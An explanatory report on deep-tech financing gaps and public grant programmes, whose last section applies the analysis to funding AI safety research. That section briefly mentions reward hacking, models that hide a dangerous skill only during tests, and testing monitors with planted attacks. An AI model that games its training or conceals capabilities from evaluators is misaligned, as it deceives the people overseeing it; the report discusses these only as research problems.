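A good start-up could try to prove its quality by explaining its invention fully to investors, but ideas are easy to copy, and one of those investors may also back a competitor.

Borrowing is no easier, because banks lend against things they can sell if the borrower fails to pay, such as buildings and standard machines. At least half of research spending goes on the wages of scientists and engineers, and much of the knowledge it produces is in their heads and leaves when they do. Loans also require regular payments, and a company with no product to sell has no regular income. Insurance against failure wouldn't work either, because people who were paid for failing would have less reason to succeed. Arrow thought the best private solution was a large corporation with many small projects, which could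 act as its own insurer.

It is harder to tell whether the gap exists in practice. The ideal test would be to give extra cash to randomly chosen firms. If they spent it on research, they must have had good projects that they couldn't afford. Nobody has done this, so economists check whether research spending rises when firms have more cash. But a firm often has more cash because its products are selling well, which is also a good reason to do more research. One study that Hall and Lerner describe found a strong effect for young American high-tech firms between 1990 and 2004 but little effect for mature ones. Another found no effect for large German manufacturers. Hall and Lerner conclude that small and new firms in research-heavy industries pay more for capital, and that the evidence for large firms is mixed.

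Even a real gap doesn't always justify a subsidy. An investor who demands a 15% annual return for ten years instead of 5% values a project the same as one who demands 5% but thinks the chance of success is 8% instead of 20%. If investors are wrong to be this pessimistic, society loses a project with a net value of $146 million. If 8% is about right, the project is barely worth its cost even counting all the benefits to other people, and the government has spent $51 million because it believed founders whom investors were right to doubt. A government therefore needs some reason to think that it can judge projects better than investors do, or that it can bear the risk more cheaply.

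Poor information can also lead investors to fund too many projects. *Funding Gaps*, a symposium on government policies in this area, covers theories of over-lending as well as cases of too little finance. If a bank can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, it has to charge them all the same interest rate. Good borrowers then pay more than they should and bad ones pay less, so some bad projects go ahead that would otherwise have been too expensive.

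### Ten years and several stages

Venture capital exists partly to close the financing gap. A venture investor specialises in a few industries, examines a company closely before investing, and often sits on its board afterwards. The contract may let the investor take control if the company does badly. These practices make it easier for the investor to judge a project and harder for the founders to waste the money. But the way venture funds work suits some technologies much better than others.

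A fund usually lasts ten years, and the pension funds, other institutions and rich people who put money into it expect it back by the end. The fund's managers spend the first few years choosing companies, keep some money aside to invest more in the ones that do well, and then have to sell their stakes. If they first invest in a company in the fund's third year, they have seven years left to find a buyer. Deep-tech companies can take up to 15 years to earn any revenue, so the managers will often have to sell before then.

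Long waits also make projects less attractive to investors. An investor who wants 15% a year needs about four times the original investment after 10 years and about eight times after 15. If the project in the example paid off in year 15 instead of year 10, its expected payoff would be worth $25 million to investors, half as much.

A fund doesn't need the company to have revenue as long as other investors will buy the shares, as they did when a fusion company went public. But the fund then depends on how willing those investors are to buy when it wants to sell. Hall and Lerner describe how the money flowing into American venture funds grew tenfold in the early 1980s and then shrank every year from 1987 to 1991. A company that needs another $200 million in a year like 1991 may fail to raise it even if it has done nothing wrong.

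The other important feature of venture capital is staged investment, in which the fund pays a little at a time and stops if the results are bad. Suppose that a $10 million experiment would show whether the $100 million project can work. Investors pay for the experiment, and 80% of the time it fails and they stop. They pay the remaining $90 million only in the other 20% of cases. On average they spend:

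$10 million + 20% × $90 million = $28 million

The payoff was worth $49 million to investors who demand 15%, so the cheap experiment is enough to get them to fund the project without a grant. (This ignores the short delay between the two payments.)

Now suppose the only convincing experiment is a $70 million pilot plant. Average spending is $70 million plus 20% of $30 million, or $76 million, and investors refuse again. They will invest only if the test costs less than about $37 million. A software company can often find out whether people want its product by releasing a rough version, while a steel company may have to build most of a plant to run a convincing test.

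Venture investors have plenty of money overall. They put more than $250 billion into start-ups in 2019, up from less than $40 billion in 2009, according to Nanda's *Financing “Tough Tech” Innovation* (2020). But a disproportionate amount went to innovations that could pay off quickly, and relatively less went to technologies that were slow and expensive to test. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Lerner and Nanda worry that only a "very narrow band" of technologies meets venture investors' requirements, and that a small number of investors decide where much of the money goes.

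These problems come together in the valley of death, the stage at which a project is too applied for research grants and too unproven for private investors. Imagine a university group with a new way to make steel:

1. A research grant pays for laboratory experiments, and the process makes a few grams of good steel.
2. The group starts a company and wants to build a pilot plant. Its old funder refuses, because the plant is engineering rather than new science.
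3. Venture funds like the idea, but they want to know whether the process works on a large scale before they pay for a large plant.
4. Banks want something they can sell if the company fails, and hardly anybody would buy a used experimental steel plant.
5. Steel buyers won't sign a contract until they know the price, which nobody will know until the plant is running.

Everyone is waiting for evidence that can't be produced without more funding. Each of them may still be acting sensibly, and many projects should end at this stage, because much of what works in a laboratory is useless outside it. Expensive tests are also a cost to society, not only to investors. To call the valley of death a market failure, we have to show that the project would be worth its full cost, including the tests. The project in the example would be worth it, because society spends $76 million on average to get benefits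 worth $246 million.

### Selling to a bigger company

A third explanation is the price start-ups get when they are sold, which could be low even if investors were well informed and knowledge didn't leak. Many start-ups develop a technology and then sell themselves to a bigger company that already has factories and customers. Arora, Fosfuri and Rønde (2024), in *The missing middle*, argue that start-ups get a particularly bad price if the technology is hard both to develop and to bring to market, as is typical of deep tech.

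Their example is Biomason, which grows cement with bacteria. The best buyer could be a marine contractor protecting shorelines, a mining company controlling dust or a maker of decorative tiles, and nobody will know which until Biomason has done more research. So it can't agree on a price in advance. By the time it negotiates, it has already spent the research money, and the buyer has no need to cover that cost.

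How much this hurts depends on what the start-up can do if it walks away. Suppose that a finished product is worth $150 million and costs $100 million in total, so that every project creates a net value of $50 million. The best buyer can bring it to market at the normal cost. The start-up, or any other buyer, would have to spend three times as much on that part. The start-up and the best buyer split equally whatever they gain by making a deal. This gives the following results, in millions of dollars:

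| Type of project | Cost of developing the technology | Cost of bringing it to market | Price of the start-up | Start-up's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly technical, such as a drug | 90 | 10 | 130 | 40 |
| Both, such as a new material | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Mostly commercial, such as an app | 10 | 90 | 30 | 20 |

The drug company has spent a lot, but it could bring the drug to market itself for $30 million and keep $120 million, so a buyer has to offer more than that. The app company can't afford to bring its product to market alone, so it gets a low price, but it has spent only $10 million. The materials company has already spent $50 million and also has little bargaining power, because bringing its product to market alone would cost another $150 million, which is all the product is worth. It accepts $50 million and makes no profit. Investors who expect this won't fund it, even though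 it would have created as much value as the others.

This result comes from a model that Arora and colleagues have not tested on data. They also discuss the possibility that deep tech is worth less to society as well as to investors, because it takes so much time and money to find out whether a project works. If more companies wanted to buy deep-tech start-ups, prices would rise, and on Arora and colleagues' theory people would found more of them. Extra buyers would make little difference if expensive testing were the whole problem.

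The reason for the shortage also affects what a government should do about it. Private investors in this model have plenty of money and fully understand the projects, so a public fund that demanded the same return would turn down the same companies.

### Do deep-tech funds earn more?

Some consultancies report that deep-tech funds earn higher returns than ordinary venture funds. This seems to weaken the case for subsidies, because it is odd to ask taxpayers to help an industry that already earns above-market returns.

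The return figures need some care. Definitions of deep tech differ, and it's tempting to include a company after it has become famous. Funds that did badly may not report their results, and young funds often report what their shares were worth at the last sale rather than money received. Hall and Lerner describe a similar problem in studies of venture capital that count only companies that have gone public, been bought or gone bust, and leave out those the funds still hold. They also cite evidence that the same managers tend to do well in one fund after another, so a high average for a few deep-tech funds might reflect who ran them.

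Economists don't even agree on whether returns to venture capital as a whole are high. Hall and Lerner write that they may lag behind the stock market, which they call a puzzle. A chapter in *The Handbook of Technology and Innovation Management*, whose conclusion shares some of Hall and Lerner's wording, says that returns remain high and that this suggests investors demand high returns before they will fund a start-up.

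If deep-tech funds do earn more, that fits the financing gap well. Investors who insist on 15% will pick only projects expected to return at least that much, so their average return will look excellent. The $100 million project is expected to double its investors' money in ten years, or about 7% a year. They turn it down, so it never appears in the fund's results, although a firm with its own money would gladly have done it. But high returns could also be luck or a fair reward for risk. If they were neither, and nothing kept other investors out, those investors would bid up the price of deep-tech start-ups until the advantage disappeared.

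Low returns would weaken the theory of a financing gap, because it's hard to argue that start-ups can't get capital on fair terms if their investors would have earned more in an ordinary stock market fund. Low returns wouldn't refute the argument about spillovers, because a fund's return includes only the value that its companies capture.

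## Do public grants and public venture capital close the deep-tech gap?

There is good evidence that small grants for early tests have helped young technology companies raise private money. The evidence for public venture capital is weaker, and it mostly supports mixing public and private money. Governments have had more trouble with large demonstration plants, which are among the most expensive steps in deep tech.

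A grant's effect is hard to measure because officials try to pick good companies, and good companies often succeed anyway. In 2000, Josh Lerner and Scott Wallsten each published a study of the early years of the same American grant programme. Lerner found that companies with grants grew more than similar companies without them, while Wallsten found that the grants had crowded out private money. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, thinks economists disagree about such programmes partly because they have struggled to show what the grants caused.

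### Winners and near misses

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982. In 2013 the Department of Energy's version offered companies Phase 1 grants of up to $150,000 for about nine months of early tests. Winners could then apply for Phase 2 grants of up to $1 million for two more years of development. The government took no shares in return.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, got around much of the difficulty by comparing companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The department runs many small competitions on topics such as solar-powered desalination, with about ten applicants in each. Officials rank the applicants, and a separate office decides how many to fund, usually one or two. If it funds two, the company in second place gets $150,000 and the company in third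 place gets nothing, although the officials thought they were almost equally good. Either company might get lucky later, but over hundreds of competitions the luck should even out, and the remaining difference is the effect of the grant.

The method would fail if officials could move a favoured company above the cut-off. That would be hard, because they rank the companies before they know where the cut-off will fall. Howell also checked whether narrow winners and narrow losers differed before the competition, for example in age, patents or earlier venture capital, and found no jump at the cut-off.

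The data cover 7,436 companies that applied between 1983 and 2013, with rankings from 1995 onwards. A Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also raised the chance that the company ever sold a product or service from 52% to 63%, and winners produced almost three times as many patents as they otherwise would have. For every 100 of these grants, the government spends $15 million and nine more companies raise venture capital, which is a cost of about $1.7 million per additional company, not counting Phase 2 grants.

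Some of that venture capital could have come at the expense of the losers. If an investor has enough money for one solar company and picks the winner instead of the runner-up, the gap between them grows but total investment doesn't. Howell looked for signs that winners had harmed losers in the same competition and found none, but the study can't show whether total venture investment in energy went up. Its results also apply only to companies near the cut-off. A company that was far better than its rivals might have found investors without help.

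### A prototype or a stamp of approval

The grants may have worked by helping investors identify good companies. If so, governments could save a lot of money by certifying companies instead of funding them.

Howell tested this idea using the fact that investors can find out which companies won but never see how officials ranked them. Among both winners and losers, companies that officials ranked higher did no better than those they ranked lower, so officials were not good at spotting promising companies. A win therefore told investors very little about a company's quality, and a sensible investor would have ignored it. Howell also interviewed about 30 venture capitalists, and nearly all agreed that the grants didn't work as a stamp of approval.

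Extra cash alone probably doesn't explain why Phase 1 grants helped companies raise venture capital. If it did, the $1 million Phase 2 grants should have helped more than the $150,000 Phase 1 grants, but they had no effect on venture capital and only a modest one on patents. The most likely remaining explanation is that companies used the first grant to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wants to make electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, and its chief executive said the tests had helped.

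One likely reason venture investors don't pay for a $150,000 test themselves is that they would first have to decide which of many unproven companies to test. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, notes that new energy technologies are extremely difficult for outsiders to assess. This is the financing gap that theory predicts, and the grant's effects fit it too. The grant raised the chance of receiving venture capital by 16.8 percentage points for companies less than three years old, but by only 4.7 points for those aged ten or more, and it helped more when venture capital was scarce.

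Larger, later grants may still be useful despite the poor result for Phase 2. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of Howell's research, reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and that a disproportionate number of these non-applicants already had venture capital. The rules discouraged such companies from applying, because an applicant couldn't change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. Many of the best companies were therefore missing from the Phase 2 applicant pool.

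### Europe's larger grants

The European Union copied the American programme in 2014 and called its version the SME Instrument, after "small and medium-sized enterprises". Its main grants ranged from €0.5 million to €2.5 million and usually covered 70% of a project's cost. Four experts scored each proposal separately, and the agency funded the highest-scoring ones until that competition's budget ran out.

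*The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) used the cut-off method on 14,904 applications from 2014 to 2017, of which 719 won. A grant raised the chance of getting private equity investment by 7 to 12 percentage points, compared with an average of 4%. Winners' patents, weighted by citations from later patents, rose by 15% to 31%, and their staff grew by 24% to 33%. Winners were also at least 4 percentage points less likely to fail, a large difference given that about 6% of all applicants had failed by 2019.

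The programme also happened to create almost exactly the experiment needed to test whether certification alone helps companies. About 36% of applicants were good enough to fund but lost because there wasn't enough money. They got a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, meant to help them find other investors. Santoleri and colleagues compared companies that narrowly earned the certificate with companies that narrowly missed it and found no reliable difference in anything they measured, which makes it much more likely that the money was what helped the winners.

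Whether a grant works seems to depend on whether it is big enough to pay for a convincing test and whether good companies still want it. In America the small grants worked and the large ones mostly didn't. In Europe the large grants worked, while Santoleri and colleagues found that separate €50,000 grants for feasibility studies had no effect. The small American grants were $150,000, which can pay for a prototype that €50,000 can't. European companies could also apply for the large grant directly, so the programme didn't lose its best applicants between stages.

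Larger grants cost more for each additional company that raises private equity. The average European grant was €1.6 million, so 100 grants cost €160 million. They led 7 to 12 more companies to raise private equity, at a cost of roughly €14 million to €23 million each, about ten times the American figure. The comparison is a bit unfair to Europe, because its grants also paid for much more development work.

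Studies disagree about certification and small grants. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, found that European proof-of-concept grants led to more patents and credit, and they think the grants signalled quality to investors. They compared winners with similar-looking companies, which is less convincing than a cut-off study because the winners may have been better in ways the data don't show. The good results also don't hold everywhere. Santoleri and colleagues cite cut-off studies of a Chinese programme that had no effect on patents, survival or venture funding, and of an Italian regional programme that had no effect on average investment.

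### Grants to laboratories

All these grants went to companies. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for research whose results anyone can read, so its grants are a better test of the argument about knowledge spillovers.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied 153,076 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2005. They looked for fields that had received extra money by chance, because the NIH and drug companies both put money into promising fields, and companies might have patented more in those fields even without the grants. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and assumed that about half of a field's applications in that group would normally win. If a field such as cell signalling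 in cancer had four applications there and three won, it got a small windfall. They also adjusted for reviewers' scores, so that they wouldn't mistake better applications for luck.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a field led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range from about zero to five. A simpler comparison, which relies less on luck, gives 3.2 patents with a much narrower range. Both figures count all company patents in related areas, including those that didn't cite NIH research, so the total would not have risen if public research had only replaced research that companies would have done anyway.

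Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had paid to study. Nelson's story about Pasteur's chickens would lead us to expect this, since a company working on one disease has little reason to pay for discoveries about another. Neither a prototype nor a certificate explains the result, because a drug company can use a published finding without knowing who won a grant. But the benefits can take a long time. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug.

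Grants to companies can produce spillovers too. Howell suspected in 2014 that the energy grants produced few, because they seemed not to affect how often others cited the winners' patents. Instead of relying on citations, Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used the fact that some American states add their own money to federal energy grants, so similar projects get different amounts in different places. Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent by a company with a grant, others produce three more, many of them in quite different technologies. If they are right, studies that look only at the winners miss most of the resulting patents.

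Private money doesn't fully replace public money for university research. The NBER summary describes a study of 22 American universities in which a cut in federal funding nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up. The cut also doubled the researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent and reduced publications, especially of basic research. These changes happened partly because companies provided funding instead, often under contracts that gave them control over the results.

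### When the state buys shares

There seems to be no equally clean test of public venture capital. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compares companies in several countries. Those with both government-backed and private venture investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-backed ones. They were also more likely to reach a successful exit. Places with more government-backed venture capital had more venture-funded companies and more money per company, which suggests that public funds mostly add to private ones.

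Selection could produce the same pattern. If strong companies attract both kinds of investors and weak companies can get only public money, companies with mixed funding will do best even if the public money does nothing. Brander and colleagues tried to control for these hidden differences in an earlier version of the study and concluded that selection didn't explain their results. That is reassuring, but their method depends on more assumptions than comparing second place with third.

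The earlier version, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), found that companies did worse when government-backed funds supplied a large share of their money, mainly when private venture capital was plentiful. The good results came only from funds that governments supported but did not own outright. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that government-backed funds in Canada crowded out private ones and gave companies less useful help.

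The European Innovation Council has since replaced the SME Instrument with an accelerator that can combine a grant with equity. The combination makes sense in theory, because a grant can pay for the test that investors want to see and public equity can then help with the larger sum needed to grow. If the company succeeds, taxpayers get some of the profit. But Santoleri and colleagues studied the years when the programme gave only grants, so their evidence doesn't show whether the equity helps. The results on public ownership are a reason for caution about the equity, because it can make the state a large shareholder.

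### Expensive failures

Private investment in deep tech can also go wrong, as it did in clean energy. In 2006 venture capitalists put $123 million into the first funding rounds of 16 clean energy companies, according to Clean Energy Trust, a nonprofit that supports such companies. Two years later they put nearly $1 billion into more than 100. The boom then collapsed, and they went back to funding about 25 new companies a year.

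*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017) estimates that venture firms spent more than $25 billion on clean energy start-ups from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half. These firms had invested heavily in deep tech rather than avoiding it out of excessive caution.

Gaddy and colleagues conclude that venture capital is the wrong model for energy innovation. A public fund with the same ten-year life and need for a quick exit would probably have lost money too. Better access to capital also doesn't fix weak demand. Clean electricity is no more useful to customers than dirty electricity, and Howell notes that technologies whose main advantage is being clean are hard to sell without a price on carbon.

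These losses also make Howell's main result look less impressive. Howell treats raising venture capital as an early sign of success, but the study covers the clean energy boom, when venture investments in the sector often lost money. The increase in companies that made sales is more encouraging, although a company needed only one sale to count.

Governments can lose money in other ways. Howell reports that critics, including Lerner, argue that public programmes may replace private investment or choose the wrong companies. Officials may favour a company for political reasons, or fund one without a workable business plan.

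The EU's Innovation Fund, which is separate from the European Innovation Council, shows how hard it is to choose large projects well. It supports technologies that cut greenhouse gas emissions, including in heavy industry, and has an estimated €40 billion for 2020 to 2030. By June 2025 it had allocated €11.6 billion to 208 projects but paid out only €331.8 million, about 3% of that amount, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Innovation Fund* (2026). Payment is slow partly because companies need years to build a plant. But the auditors also found that the fund had no structured analysis for deciding where to direct its support, and that some projects were cancelled or delayed because they weren't ready. About one project in five has failed, according to Science|Business' *Auditors question design of €40 billion clean tech fund*.

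That failure rate would be excellent for a venture fund, but it is more worrying here because a fund that pays for large plants should be choosing technologies that have already passed cheaper tests. The good evidence for grants comes from prototypes and development projects costing up to a few million, so it is of little use in judging whether governments can pick the right $500 million steel plant.

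### Somebody to take over

The most successful programmes had someone ready to continue the work when government support ended. Oscilla's tests were useful partly because venture investors were willing to pay for the next stage if the results were good. NIH research reached drug companies that could develop and patent a treatment.

The US Air Force has run two kinds of SBIR competition. In conventional competitions, it asks for something very specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. Since 2018 it has also run open competitions, in which companies propose anything they think the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later venture investment by 5.4 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average chance for open applicants, according to the Cato Institute (2022). Open awards also made the military more likely to adopt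 the technology, while conventional awards had no measurable effect on either outcome, according to the NBER summary.

Open competitions attracted more start-ups and fewer established defence contractors, which explains part of the difference. But even among companies that had entered both kinds of competition, the open ones helped more. A company with an open award can develop one product for both the Air Force and private customers, whereas a highly specialised aircraft coating may have no other buyer.

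Some companies keep winning grants without needing a customer. Schonander (2026) looked at the companies that earned the most from the Department of Defense's Phase 1 and Phase 2 awards, and found that only nine were also among the top earners from Phase 3, when an agency buys the technology. In the energy programme, each earlier award a company had won reduced the effect of the next one on its patents by 20%. Howell's research suggests that grants crowd out private investment among larger companies with many awards. Limiting repeat awards would be an easy improvement, although it would also exclude the occasional company that keeps having good ideas.

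Governments can also waste money by subsidising investors. More than 14 countries and most American states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. The NBER summary reports that the American credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not lead to more high-tech start-ups or jobs. Many deals would have happened anyway, often because the investors were insiders or relatives of the founder. Professional investors hoping for an enormous success hardly cared about the credit.

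Public money is therefore most likely to attract private money when it goes to a young company that can't get funding elsewhere, pays for a test that would change investors' minds, and leads to something a private investor or customer would want. A grant can still be worthwhile if it doesn't meet the last condition. If a laboratory discovers that an old, cheap drug treats a second disease, patients can benefit even if no company ever makes money from it. But the government can't then expect an investor to fund the next round of research, and will have to pay for that too.

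## Do cost, uncertainty and the valley of death hold safety research back?

Most safety research costs far less than deep tech, and its funders want results within a few years. Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because it can remain after the research is finished. Researchers outside the big AI companies also face an obstacle that isn't part of the deep-tech argument, because the companies decide who may study their newest models.

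### What projects cost

BlueDot's grants start at $100, and the average is about $7,200. These examples, from Manifund and Coefficient Giving, show how costs rise from there:

| What the money pays for | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A small project | BlueDot's Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 |
| One researcher | Schmidt Sciences' fellowships for 2027 | $160,000 |
| A project on how AI agents interact | The larger awards in a joint call by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | $300,000 to $1 million over one or two years |
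| A university project on interpretability or control | AI Forge, an American government programme | About $1.5 million over one year |
| An established research group | Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years |
| A large new organisation | Resolution | $160 million |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised 25 times as much as Resolution's grant and has yet to sell any electricity. Most safety projects are much closer to the top of the table. A theorist needs little more than a salary, so a fellowship might pay for a year's work on corrigibility.

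Experiments need computing too, though often not much. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models (training finished models further). The research has to be on open-weight models, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download. One suggested experiment is to train a model to defend computers and then measure how much better it has become at attacking them. At $2.50 an hour per chip, an invented but plausible price, $50,000 would rent about 28 chips for a month.

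Some questions cost far more to study. Developers can try to make a model safer by removing dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from the text it learns from. A researcher can test this on a small model, but finding out whether it works on a model the size of a commercial one means training a model that size, probably twice, with and without the dangerous material. Studies of how a problem changes as models get stronger also need strong models. In reward hacking, for example, a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. A researcher who has seen this only in weak models can't be sure how it will look in the strongest ones.

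According to Manifund, the chip company Nvidia promised in October 2026 to provide $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, a huge amount for academics, but Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every day in the first half of 2026.

A funder with enough money could still rent a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. So researchers outside these companies lack computing power mostly because they lack money.

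### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Safety researchers can run short of computing power even at a company that has plenty. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

According to half a dozen people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never got close to that share, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team published one paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the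 company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI later replied that it had meant the pledge to cover safety work across the whole company and was still keeping it. Outsiders can't easily check this because the pledge was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had grown fourfold by 2025, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 5% of the new total.

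The high cost of chips doesn't fully explain what happened, because OpenAI had the chips and gave them to other teams. In the economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a company with a fixed amount of computing can do more safety work only by taking computing from customers or from research that makes models more powerful. More investment would let a company buy more chips, but it would still have to choose among these uses.

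Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and the company decided for itself what to count as safety. If half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure went to research, which is a guess, 6% of that half would still be more than $500 million a year.

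### Access to the newest models

All AI safety researchers except theorists need some access to models or to companies' internal records. Some only need to send questions to a released model, which anyone can pay to do, and the data company Mercor's $5 million safety fund will pay for this kind of use. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, which the leading companies keep secret, so outsiders usually study open-weight models instead. Evaluators who want to test a model before its release need the developer's permission, and researchers studying how well a company monitors its own AI agents need that company's internal records.

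METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. In 2026 it got unusually good access to Anthropic, which invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. The work took about 11 weeks, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they let it use their models for free.

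Even then, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. But other researchers can't check those conclusions against evidence they can't see, and a bigger donation to METR wouldn't have changed that.

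A very rich funder could try to avoid the problem by training its own frontier model. The computing alone might cost billions of dollars a year, more than all 13 funders expect to give in 2026, and the funder would add another competitor to the race that worries many safety researchers.

Fusion start-ups don't have this access problem because they build the machines they study. The closest deep-tech equivalent might be a start-up that can test its invention only in a rival's factory. AI companies can solve the problem at little expense if they want to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Anthropic could withdraw that access unless a law required it.

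### Can funders recognise good research?

Small grants seem a good way to deal with uncertainty, for the same reason that venture investors like cheap tests, provided the funder can recognise good work. Suppose a funder gives $30,000 each to 100 projects, ten of which are good, and then another $1 million to each of the ten it likes best. This costs $13 million and funds all ten good projects if the funder can recognise them, but only one, on average, if it chooses no better than chance.

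Real funders are presumably somewhere in between, but nobody seems to have measured where. Measuring it would take a study like Howell's of energy grants, with a record of how reviewers ranked the projects and a good measure of how the projects turned out. Safety research has no obvious outcome measure equivalent to a company's first sale.

Reviewers can disagree even about whether a project would do more good than harm. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of outside organisations in 2026 for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants that were disputed on this point. The fund's process caused confusion and delays that year, and some applicants its evaluators had recommended did not get their money through it.

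Some kinds of research are easier to judge after they are done. A funder can test a monitor by planting attacks and counting how many it catches, and mathematicians can check a proof. The Corrigibility Research Fund has paid $75,000 in prizes for finished work, so it didn't have to bet on proposals. But a correct proof may not apply to the systems that companies end up building.

Good test results can be misleading too. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a model that seems to have lost a dangerous skill may only be suppressing it, so an attacker could restore it with a little fine-tuning. The model could also be hiding the skill only during tests. Researchers usually want to know whether a method will work on a future model that is much more capable than any they can test. A steel plant's owners will find out if their process fails, but a safety method could pass every test for years and still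 fail the first time it is needed to prevent harm.

In deep tech, the financing gap is supposed to arise because founders know more about their projects than investors do. AI safety researchers may know more than funders about their own skill, but often neither group knows whether a method will work on a much stronger model, so giving funders the researchers' information wouldn't solve the problem. Funders can reduce this risk by spreading their money over many methods, as long as the methods don't all depend on the same mistaken assumption about future AI.

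So far, uncertainty hasn't stopped donors from deciding quickly. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in an average of five days, and a typical Coefficient Giving grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. These donors may be making many mistakes, but they clearly don't insist on proof before funding a project.

### How long funders can wait

Deep-tech companies need patient investors because they may have nothing to sell for 15 years. Safety funders tend to worry instead that the research will arrive too late. Coefficient Giving has a team planning for the possibility that AI will transform the world within the next few years. It also thinks money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

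Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI advances enough to make a piece of safety research useless. A two-year project then has an 81% chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has only a 35% chance. This reduces the value of slow research about as much as raising an investor's required annual return by 11 percentage points would. In deep tech, a high required return can be a sign of market failure, but in AI safety, favoring faster projects could make sense for society if the 10% estimate is about right.

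Grant lengths partly reflect this. BlueDot's grants for new projects last 6 to 12 months, and Redwood's grant lasts two years. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German funder, plans to spend €50 million over a longer period of three to seven years.

Funders who expect powerful AI soon could neglect slow work, especially theory. For example, a funder who expects dangerous systems in three years has little reason to support a mathematician who needs eight years to understand a problem. But if AI progress turned out to be slow, that work would have been worth starting earlier. Coefficient says most of its work is worth doing even if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, and its other AI teams plan for a range of dates, which reduces this risk. Fast progress also makes short experiments less useful, because the models they study soon become outdated. Chan and Huamani report METR's estimate that Anthropic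 was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### From paper to product

A new steel process can stall because nobody will pay for a large plant before seeing one work. An AI company already has the equivalent of that plant, so if its own researchers invent a safety method, they can try it on a real model without raising money, provided their managers agree.

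Reinforcement learning from human feedback moved easily from research to products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, which took less than an hour in total. OpenAI later tried the method on language models. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in January 2022, and ChatGPT that November. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

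The method took five years to reach a mass-market product, which is quick by deep-tech standards. It was cheap, it worked, and above all it made the model much more pleasant to use, so OpenAI would have had a good reason to adopt it even if nobody there had cared about safety.

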